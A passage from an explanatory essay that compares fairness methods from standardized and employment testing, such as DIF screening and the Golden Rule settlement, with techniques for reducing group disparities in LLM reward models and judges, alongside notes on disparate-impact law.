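The opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But federal enforcement has shrunk. The National Law Review also reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has stopped investigating disparate impact, over the objection of a commissioner who pointed to biases in AI hiring tools. In October the White House received the EEOC's proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Education Department dropped its own disparate impact rule for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

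Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) presents a reply to the Justice Department's opinion by two law professors, who say that the department misdescribed the standard of proof and misread the statute. Whoever is right, section 106, which the opinion doesn't discuss, still applies.

### Preferences are usually not a contest

Most objections to adjusting test scores assume that people are competing for limited places. If an employer raises one applicant's score, another may lose the job. But a chatbot can give one user long answers and another short ones without making either worse off. This doesn't conflict with merit either, because the criterion is what each user wants.

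One objection to giving each group its own scoring rule applies even when people aren't competing with each other. A woman who likes short answers could reasonably resent getting long ones because other women like them.

Some uses of preference scores affect other people and so need a shared rule. A platform has to keep or delete a post for everybody who might read it. An employer that uses an LLM judge to rate applicants' written answers is choosing among people, and adjusting those ratings by race or sex would probably violate section 106. Scores for factual accuracy also need a shared rule. If one group tends to prefer a reassuring but wrong medical answer, a developer shouldn't give that answer a higher accuracy score for its members.

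### Separate outputs for groups of raters

*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) tests a model with separate outputs for different groups. The model predicts whether a rater will label a social media post toxic, a simpler task than predicting which of two responses a rater will choose.

A language model turns the post into a list of numbers. The system has a small network, called a head, for each of four groups of raters (Asian, Black, Latinx and White), and another for each of the same groups as the target of a post. To predict how Asian raters will judge a post about Black people, it adds the outputs of the Asian rater head and the Black target head. During training, each label changes only the two relevant heads and the parts that all groups share. This takes eight heads instead of the 16 needed to cover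 every combination of rater and target group, many of which would have very little data.

The researchers compared this design with two others. They judged each post from the viewpoint of raters who belong to the group it targets. Recall is the share of toxic posts the model flags. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged posts that are toxic. Here, F1 is averaged over groups.

| Design | F1 | Lowest and highest recall of any group | Recall gap in points |
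|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for rater and target groups | 0.65 | 53%; 70% | 17 |
| Rater's group written into the text | 0.55 | 41%; 64% | 23 |
| Heads for target groups only | 0.49 | 32%; 61% | 29 |

The gap narrowed because recall rose for every group, but least for the group that already had the highest recall. The new design also did best when a program predicted which group a post was about, although its F1 fell to 0.59.

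These gains are large, but they don't show how much knowing a rater's group adds to what a model could learn from that rater's other labels, because none of the designs used those labels. Retraining with the group labels shuffled among raters would help show whether group membership matters or the extra heads simply make a better model. The researchers also left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander people because some combinations had too few labels. A separate rule is hardest to estimate for these groups, and a shared one may fit them worst.

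This design is useful for decisions that affect everyone because the operator can choose how much weight each group's prediction gets after training. Suppose the model predicts a 70% chance that Asian raters would consider a post about Asian people toxic, and a 40% chance for each of the other three groups. With equal weights the average is 47.5%, so a platform that deletes posts above 50% would keep it. If the platform counted only the targeted group's view, it would delete the post. Gupta and colleagues treat this as a choice about values, which the platform can't settle from the data.

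### Group labels or a person's own choices?

A personalized reward model can learn directly from what someone has chosen before. In a simple version, the shared part of the model measures features of a response, such as length, formality and caution, and each person has a set of weights:

reward for person *u* = *w*₁ × length + *w*₂ × formality + *w*₃ × caution + …

The developer keeps the shared part fixed and estimates a new user's weights from a few choices. In practice, a model usually learns its own features, which may not have such clear names. Partial pooling matters here too, because there are few choices from each person.

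A new user's group label can predict her preferences better than the average over everyone, but it helps much less once she has made some choices of her own. Suppose people's log-odds of choosing the longer of two equally rewarded responses have a variance of 0.64 within groups, and the groups' averages have a variance of 0.09. Knowing a new user's group then removes about 12% of the uncertainty about her preference for length. After she has made 20 such choices, knowing her group removes only about 3% of the remaining uncertainty.

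Those variances are invented, but most of the evidence also suggests that group labels add little. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2023 study in which modeling raters' demographics brought limited gains. In a 2025 study by some of the same researchers, language models trained with demographic information seemed to rely more on clues about individual raters than on patterns shared across a group. Other studies found benefits, and Xu and Jurgens call the evidence mixed. They also report that the most successful models of disagreement use partial pooling, which can work across individuals, groups or both. For example, Jury Learning, a 2022 system, predicts each person's vote from information about the text, the individual rater and the rater's demographics.

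In Raj's study of PRISM, demographic traits also explained little of the variation in people's regression lines. But adjusting those lines doesn't change which of two responses ranks first, so a personalized model can give a user better answers only if it learns that she weighs features of a response differently than other people do.

To test for that, an evaluator should hold out whole people from the training data. The model would see a few of a held-out person's choices and predict the rest, and it should do so more accurately than a shared model. The evaluator should also repeat the test with those few choices replaced by a stranger's. If accuracy rises just as much, the model has learned more about the task in general but nothing about the user.

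Average accuracy across users isn't enough to judge personalization either. Lowmanstone and colleagues found that algorithms which mostly learned from individual ratings still made larger errors for people who disagreed more with others. Personalization could therefore raise average accuracy while doing the least for people whose ratings a shared model already predicts worst.

### Asking a model to take a group's view

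Prompting an LLM judge to answer as a member of a group is the least reliable of these methods, though it is tempting for small groups because it requires no new data. Elle found that naming a group in the prompt usually made reward models match that group's opinions less well. According to Xu and Jurgens, the results depend heavily on the wording and the choice of model, and the personal characteristics in the prompt explain only a small share of the variation in people's answers.

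Partial pooling would pull the estimate for a group with little data toward the average, but a prompt has no such safeguard. The model produces equally confident answers for a group well covered in its training data and for one described there mostly by outsiders. Xu and Jurgens warn that systems meant to give minorities a voice can end up repeating stereotypes about them.

### Stereotypes and privacy

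Even an accurate group rule is wrong for many members. If 68% of a group chooses the longer of two equally good answers, a rule based only on the group would give everyone in it the longer one, including the 32% who would choose the shorter one. A wrong guess about someone's group can be worse. In the college-admissions example, a chatbot could serve low-income students better by mentioning the Pell Grant only to them. But if it mistook a poor student for a rich one, she might never hear about the grant.

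Learning from a person's own choices reduces this problem but requires keeping more information about her. Gupta and colleagues describe their method as less invasive because it needs only a rater's group, not individual details. They add that group membership can itself be sensitive, and they call for consent and privacy safeguards. A history of choices can also reveal group membership without anyone asking for it. For example, someone who keeps choosing answers that affirm her faith has probably revealed her religion.

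Developers can avoid some of this by asking people what they want. A setting for shorter answers or more cautious advice doesn't require a demographic label or a stored history, and users can change it when it is wrong. It won't capture tastes that people can't describe, but for something as simple as length, it may work better than an estimate from a few dozen choices.

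## Can one shared scoring rule be repaired?

Developers can often make a shared scoring rule more accurate for everyone, but this may not narrow the gap in accuracy between groups. Some repairs narrow the gap partly by making the rule less accurate for the people whose preferences it predicted best. Testing researchers tried versions of most of these repairs on admissions and hiring tests, some of them decades ago.

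### Adding the missing predictor

Two groups' regression lines can differ because the equation leaves out something that affects the outcome. Suppose an employer predicts job performance from a personality test alone. Two groups of applicants have the same average personality score but differ by 0.8 standard deviations in average ability, which is unrelated to personality. If each standard deviation of ability raises performance by 0.3 standard deviations, one group will perform 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 standard deviations better on average at every personality score. The employer would find this difference in the intercepts even though nothing is wrong with the personality test. Adding an ability test to the equation would remove the difference.

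*Differential prediction and the use of multiple predictors* (Sackett, Laczo and Lippe, 2003) checked how often an omitted variable changes the conclusion about test bias, using data on US soldiers from the Army's Project A. It looked for differences by race in 79 pairings of a personality measure with a performance measure. The usual analysis, which uses one predictor at a time, found intercept differences in 45 pairings and slope differences in 7. Adding a general factor from the military's aptitude tests changed the conclusion about the intercept in 32 pairings and about the slope in 3. So the usual analysis can easily make a test look biased when the difference comes from a variable missing from the equation.

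The repair works only if someone can find and measure the missing variable. The College Board's equation already included high school grades and three SAT sections, and it still overpredicted Black students' grades. Adding a variable that mostly stands in for group membership, such as a postal code, is a bad way to make the lines meet.

For a reward model, the missing predictor is often something about the user. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another like long answers. In both groups, people who like long answers choose the longer response 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. The first group then chooses the longer response 64% of the time and the second 52%. A reward model given each user's stated taste could predict both groups' choices with a single rule, and it would treat two people with the same taste alike whatever their group.

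Researchers could test this with PRISM, whose participants stated what they value in an answer. They could train one reward model with those statements in its input and another without them, then compare the groups' regression lines. Training matters here because describing a group in the prompt usually didn't help Elle's reward models, which had not been trained to use such information. Stated values may predict choices poorly, since someone who says she values facts most may still pick the friendlier answer.

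### Removing or rewriting questions

Test developers screen questions for differential item functioning (DIF) and can drop flagged questions they can't justify keeping. This can have little effect on total scores. If rural students are 10 percentage points less likely to answer one question correctly than equally able students elsewhere, removing it reduces their average disadvantage on the whole test by a tenth of a question.

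The method also limits what a developer can find. City and rural students who answered 40 of 60 questions correctly have the same total, so if the rural students did worse on some questions, they must have done better on others by an amount that exactly offsets the difference. A developer who removes the questions that most favor each group will leave the balance between the groups about where it was.

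Zhang, Dorans and Matthews-Lopez (2005), in *Using DIF Dissection Method to Assess Effects of Item Deletion*, studied how reported scores change when ETS deletes a question with sizable DIF from the SAT's verbal section. Deleting the question that most disadvantaged a group affected that group's scores the most, and a standard DIF statistic predicted the effects. Deleting such questions therefore shifts scores in the expected direction, even if each question contributes little.

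Some questions with DIF belong on the test. Burton and Burton give the example of the College Board's science tests, which require some mathematics. The mathematics can be unusually hard for women and for some minority students, who on average take fewer advanced math courses. Test developers avoid such questions when they can, but a physics test needs some mathematics to measure knowledge of physics.

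Test makers can instead rewrite a question and keep its subject. In *Revising SAT-Verbal Items to Eliminate Differential Item Functioning*, Curley and Schmitt (1993) chose 7 sentence completions and 16 analogies with extreme DIF, revised them systematically and gave them to students again. An experiment like this can also test explanations for DIF. If replacing one word makes the DIF disappear, that word was probably the cause.

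### The Golden Rule settlement

The best-known attempt to narrow a gap by selecting questions came from a lawsuit. The Golden Rule Insurance Company and several Black job applicants sued ETS and the Illinois insurance department over the state's licensing exam for insurance agents, and the parties settled in 1984, after eight years. As Toch (1984) reported in *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit*, ETS agreed to prefer questions that at least 40% of Black test takers and at least 40% of white test takers answered correctly, with a difference of less than 15 percentage points between the two groups. Within each subject area, ETS would use the questions with the smallest differences first.

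In 1985, 83% of white and 59% of Black test takers passed the life insurance exam, according to *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* (Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt, 1989). Shapiro had been the company's testing consultant, and Slutsky and Watt were partners in the law firm that represented it.

The rule is flawed because it compares all Black test takers with all white ones without first matching them on knowledge. Suppose 80% of city applicants and 60% of rural applicants know a point of insurance law. If a question is clear and only those who know the point can answer it, the groups' success rates will differ by 20 points. Now suppose a question is muddled, so that only 80% of applicants who know the point get it right, along with 40% of the rest. Then 72% of city applicants and 64% of rural applicants will get it right. That difference is only 8 points, so the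 rule favors the muddled question over the clear one.

*Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) applied the procedure to SAT questions. It concluded that the procedure was ineffective at detecting biased questions and might make tests less reliable and less valid.

Shapiro and his coauthors reply that the settlement makes no assumption about bias. They argue that if two questions cover the same material equally well, fairness requires using the one with the smaller racial difference. That is hard to dispute when the questions are equally good, but the questions in the example above aren't.

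The company's side also reported that, with education held constant, the Black pass rate rose between 1985 and 1987 by far more than chance would explain (4.5 standard errors), while the white rate hardly changed. We can't tell from this comparison how large the improvement was, and the people taking the exam may also have changed. The figures for individual questions are more informative. On the general part of the 1986 life insurance exam, the average racial difference per question was 10.7 percentage points over six older forms of the test and 8.9 points over three forms assembled under the settlement.

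The new forms didn't seem to be worse tests. The average correlation between a question and the rest of the exam was 0.46 on the older forms and 0.45 on the new ones. But Shapiro and colleagues also complain that ETS apparently gave the settlement's rule lower priority than its usual criteria, which included a minimum for that correlation. The Illinois data therefore show what a mild version of the rule does. Toch also reported that ETS estimated the "overwhelming majority" of existing questions already met the standard, which left little to change.

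### Filtering preference data

A developer who copied the Golden Rule would discard the response pairs on which groups disagree most. This could make an audit look better without helping anyone. In the earlier example of two groups that disagree on one pair in ten, removing the disputed pairs from the test data would raise the smaller group's agreement rate from 82% to 90%, the same as the larger group's. But members of the smaller group would still get the answer they liked less whenever they asked that kind of question.

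Filtering is easier to defend when the disagreement comes from a fault in the data, such as a mistranslated response. But a real difference in taste is part of what the model is supposed to learn, just as mathematics is part of what a physics test is supposed to measure.

Data augmentation is the counterpart of rewriting a question, and it suits groups of texts better than groups of raters. Suppose a reward model favors comments that begin with "I am a woman." The developer can make two copies of each training pair, adding the sentence to the better comment in one copy and to the worse comment in the other. The sentence then no longer helps to predict which comment people preferred, so training doesn't push the model to reward it. Kumar and colleagues, who found this bias, also reported that a data augmentation strategy reduced it. The method requires that the developer can add or remove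 the feature cleanly. This is simple for a single sentence but harder for a dialect, because the model could learn from the flaws of a clumsy translation instead of from the dialect itself.

### Correcting the equation

Researchers can also leave the test alone and correct its predictions. Austin and French (2020), in *Adjusting Group Intercept and Slope Bias in Predictive Equations*, tried this on 485,490 students aged 15 in 68 countries and regions. They predicted each student's mathematics score from eight questions about confidence in mathematics, first with one line for everyone and then with two corrections for each country. One correction moved the line up or down, and the other made it steeper or flatter. For Brazil, the corrections lowered the intercept from 470 to 403 and nearly halved the slope.

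On average, the common line's predictions differed from those of a line fitted to each country separately by 7.8% before correction, 4.2% after the intercept correction, and 3.2% after both corrections. The corrections helped most in countries that the common line fitted badly. In 11 countries they did not reduce the difference, which was already small.

This method hardly repairs a shared rule, since every country gets its own numbers. Calculating the intercept correction also requires the country's own mathematics scores, and a researcher who has those could simply fit a separate line. Austin and French wanted a method that stays manageable with dozens of groups, but they tested it on the same data they had used to calculate the corrections. They did not recommend using it without further evaluation, because legal and practical questions and other unknowns remained.

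### Recalibrating for everyone

Recalibration applies the same correction to everyone. The simplest kind for a reward model multiplies every margin by one number. Suppose that at a margin of 2, one group chooses the higher-scored response 88% of the time and another chooses it 73% of the time. If a developer multiplies all margins by 0.75, the prediction for both groups falls from 88% to 82%, which is 6 points too low for the first group and 9 too high for the second. This spreads the error more evenly, but no single prediction can match both groups.

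In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in a model that predicts whether people will consider a text ironic. Men labeled 32% of the texts ironic and women 30%, but the two groups' majority verdicts differed on 26% of the texts. The researchers scored the model separately against the men's and women's labels using the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between predicted and actual shares, so lower is better.

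A model trained on majority verdicts scored 0.283 for men and 0.318 for women. Recalibration improved these scores to 0.212 and 0.249, and training on the full distribution of labels improved them slightly more, to 0.205 and 0.244. Both groups gained a lot because the original model was overconfident about both. But the gap between them did not narrow. It was 0.035 originally, 0.037 after recalibration and 0.039 after training on the full distribution. The model makes one prediction for each text, so it can't represent a text that men find ironic and women don't.

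Bisharat and colleagues point out that part of the gap may come from one group having fewer labels or more varied ones, not from the model. They also call their result limited because it covers one pair of groups and a low-stakes task.

Recalibration is still worth doing because it takes so little work. The researchers' main data set contained 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, each rated for severity by five people. On this data, dividing the model's outputs by a single number removed about half of the error that any model could remove. A more flexible correction with 12 adjustable numbers did better, and it worked equally well whether the researchers fitted it to one rating per comment or to all five.

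### A better criterion and more balanced data

If the lines differ because the outcome is badly measured, the solution is to measure the outcome better. College grades depend on which courses a student takes. Aguinis and Culpepper cite average grades of 3.36 in education and 2.78 in chemistry. Suppose harder grading caused the whole difference of 0.58. If one group had 10 percentage points more chemistry students than another and 10 points fewer education students, its average grade would be about 0.06 lower for that reason alone. In 1990, Young estimated students' achievement while allowing for the difficulty of their courses, and admissions data predicted these estimates more accurately than they predicted ordinary grades.

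Professors can also grade some groups more harshly or leniently than others. Adjusting for course difficulty would not remove this bias, which is hard to detect from grades alone.

For preference data, a better criterion means clearer instructions, repeated judgments and responses that include what people want, as the section on faulty data described. Developers can also change whose choices they collect. In Chakraborty and colleagues' simulation, going from a ten-to-one mix to equal numbers raised accuracy for the smaller group from 42% to 70% and lowered the larger group's accuracy by only about five points. But GPT-4 simulated the raters, and real groups may differ less or in ways harder to reconcile.

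Developers who can't recruit more people can give more weight to the smaller group's existing choices, but this makes estimates less precise. If a data set has 900 choices from one group and 100 from another, each of the 100 has to count nine times as much as each of the others for the groups to have equal influence. For estimating an average, the weighted data are then only about as informative as 360 ordinary choices. An unusual person in the smaller group also counts nine times as much, which is a good reason to recruit more people when possible.

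Balancing the data can't create a ranking that suits both groups when they want opposite things. If the two groups in the first section's 80/20 example are weighted equally, the pooled preference for A is 50%. The reward model then gives A and B the same score, although almost everyone has a firm preference between them.

### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimizes the average penalty, so a small group has little influence. A developer can instead use worst-group training, which minimizes the average penalty of whichever group has the highest one. In the 80/20 example, the usual reward model gives A a margin of 1.05, and the average penalty is 0.41 for the larger group and 1.24 for the smaller. Worst-group training would set the margin to 0, which raises the larger group's penalty and lowers the smaller group's, so that both are 0.69. The model would then again give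 equal scores to a pair on which the groups disagree.

Maximizing the worst-off group's benefit is more useful when there is a third answer that both groups find acceptable. Suppose the larger group is 80% of people. Answer A is worth 10 points to each of them and nothing to the smaller group, B is worth nothing to the larger group and 10 points to each person in the smaller one, and C is worth 7 points to everyone. A has the highest average, at 8 points per person, but a developer who maximizes the worst-off group's benefit would choose C. In the grief example, C might be an answer that asks the person whether her faith is a comfort.

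*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) applies this idea to the chatbot rather than the reward model. The method groups raters by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and then trains one chatbot to maximize the average reward of whichever group has the lowest. The paper reports that win rates were more than 16% higher on average than with ordinary training, and over 33% higher for minority groups, without a loss for the majority.

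Rewards are hard to compare across groups, though, because they have no natural zero point. If one group's reward model gave every response 5 more points, that group might never count as the worst off. The developer has to choose a common baseline, such as the old chatbot's answers, and measure how much each group prefers the new chatbot's answers to it. The choice of baseline can determine which groups the training helps.

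Worst-group training can also go wrong when one group's judgments are noisier. Suppose two groups both prefer A, but one chooses it 90% of the time and the other only 70%, because its members are less consistent. The second group has the higher penalty even with the best possible model, so worst-group training fits the margin to that group alone, lowering it from 2.2, which suits the first group, to 0.85. A still ranks first, but predictions for the first group get worse. A fairer target would be how far each group's penalty is above the lowest it could be, but estimating that requires repeated judgments, which few data sets contain.

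### Making the groups' rewards equal

Employers have long tried to reduce group differences in selection scores without losing too much accuracy. Rottman et al. (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, note that earlier algorithms for this usually handled only a few scores per applicant. Video interviews and résumés can now supply hundreds or thousands of measurements for each person, often more than there are people in the sample. An algorithm can use these measurements to shrink a group difference in many ways, but having so many also makes it easier to fit noise.

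Li and colleagues proposed a method of this kind for reward models, called Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). They began with the answers in which GPT-4o had imitated members of different groups, and selected pairs that a reward model scored very differently. They then trained the model further to minimize

(1 − λ) × average of (reward for one answer − reward for the other)² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)²

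The first term pushes the two rewards together, and the second keeps the model close to the original. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. When λ is 1, the model doesn't change. When λ is 0, a model that gives every response the same score is a perfect solution, as the researchers point out, although it would treat all groups identically only by being useless to all of them.

The table gives their results for two models. The agreement gap comes from their PRISM audit and is averaged over the nine characteristics. The last four rows are scores on standard benchmarks.

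| Measure | Gemma model: before; after | Llama model: before; after |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement gap, in points | 5.9; 3.4 | 5.5; 3.1 |
| Mean squared reward difference | 0.534; 0.078 | 2.671; 0.447 |
| Chat | 94.4; 88.8 | 91.6; 81.8 |
| Hard chat | 40.8; 37.8 | 84.9; 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9; 45.4 | 92.7; 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4; 71.1 | 94.5; 86.1 |

If these scores are the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, the Llama model's errors on ordinary chat more than doubled, from 8.4% to 18.2%, though Li and colleagues call the loss of ability slight. One likely reason is that FaRM equalizes rewards even when one answer is better. If GPT-4o wrote a thoughtful answer for one group and a stereotyped one for another, FaRM trains the model to give both the same reward.

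The second row is weak evidence of fairness. Multiplying every reward by 0.4 would reduce the squared differences by 84%, about as much as FaRM did, without changing any ranking. The researchers could rule out a change of scale by dividing the differences by the overall spread of the rewards.

The agreement gap depends on rankings, so shrinking the rewards can't explain why it fell, but random errors could. If a model starts to guess on some pairs, its agreement with every group moves toward 50%, and the gaps narrow in proportion. On the four benchmarks, the Llama model kept an average of 79% of its above-chance accuracy. The same proportional loss on PRISM would reduce the gap from 5.5 to about 4.3 points, and that reduction is half of the improvement.

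Li and colleagues say that agreement improved for groups the model had served badly and may have fallen slightly for some it had served well. If so, part of the gain is real, but we can't tell from the average gap how much. By the earlier rough calculation for PRISM, chance alone would produce an average gap of 4 to 5 points, or about 3 if individuals didn't vary. Li and colleagues also tried several values of λ and reported the model that did best on the test data, which makes the results look better than they would on new data.

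A convincing test would choose λ using one set of people and report each group's agreement in another set, before and after fairness training. It would also compare FaRM with an equally inaccurate model that has had no fairness training. FaRM would have to produce a smaller gap between groups than that model, or higher agreement for the groups where agreement had been lowest.

### What testing researchers kept

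ETS's president later said he had "made a mistake" in approving the Golden Rule settlement. Legislators in Wisconsin, Massachusetts and California introduced bills based on it. ETS opposed extending the settlement to other exams, and in 1987 it instead began screening for DIF in its teacher tests and in insurance exams outside Illinois, as Shapiro and colleagues recount.

Developers can screen for DIF before a question counts toward anyone's score, without waiting years for grades or job ratings. The evidence shows that screening finds questions that work differently for different groups, and that deleting those questions affects the expected group's scores. But it doesn't show that screening makes a test predict equally well for different groups.

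Adding omitted predictors has more direct support, because Sackett and colleagues measured how often it changed the conclusion about whether prediction differed by group. But their evidence covers only personality measures and one especially obvious omission, and most equations don't have such an easy fix.

Aguinis and Culpepper think that a test with predictive bias may need a redesign, or that institutions may have to stop using it. They also cite a 2019 review of 18 intelligence and achievement tests, which found that publishers followed four of 17 professional standards on fairness frequently, four occasionally and nine rarely.
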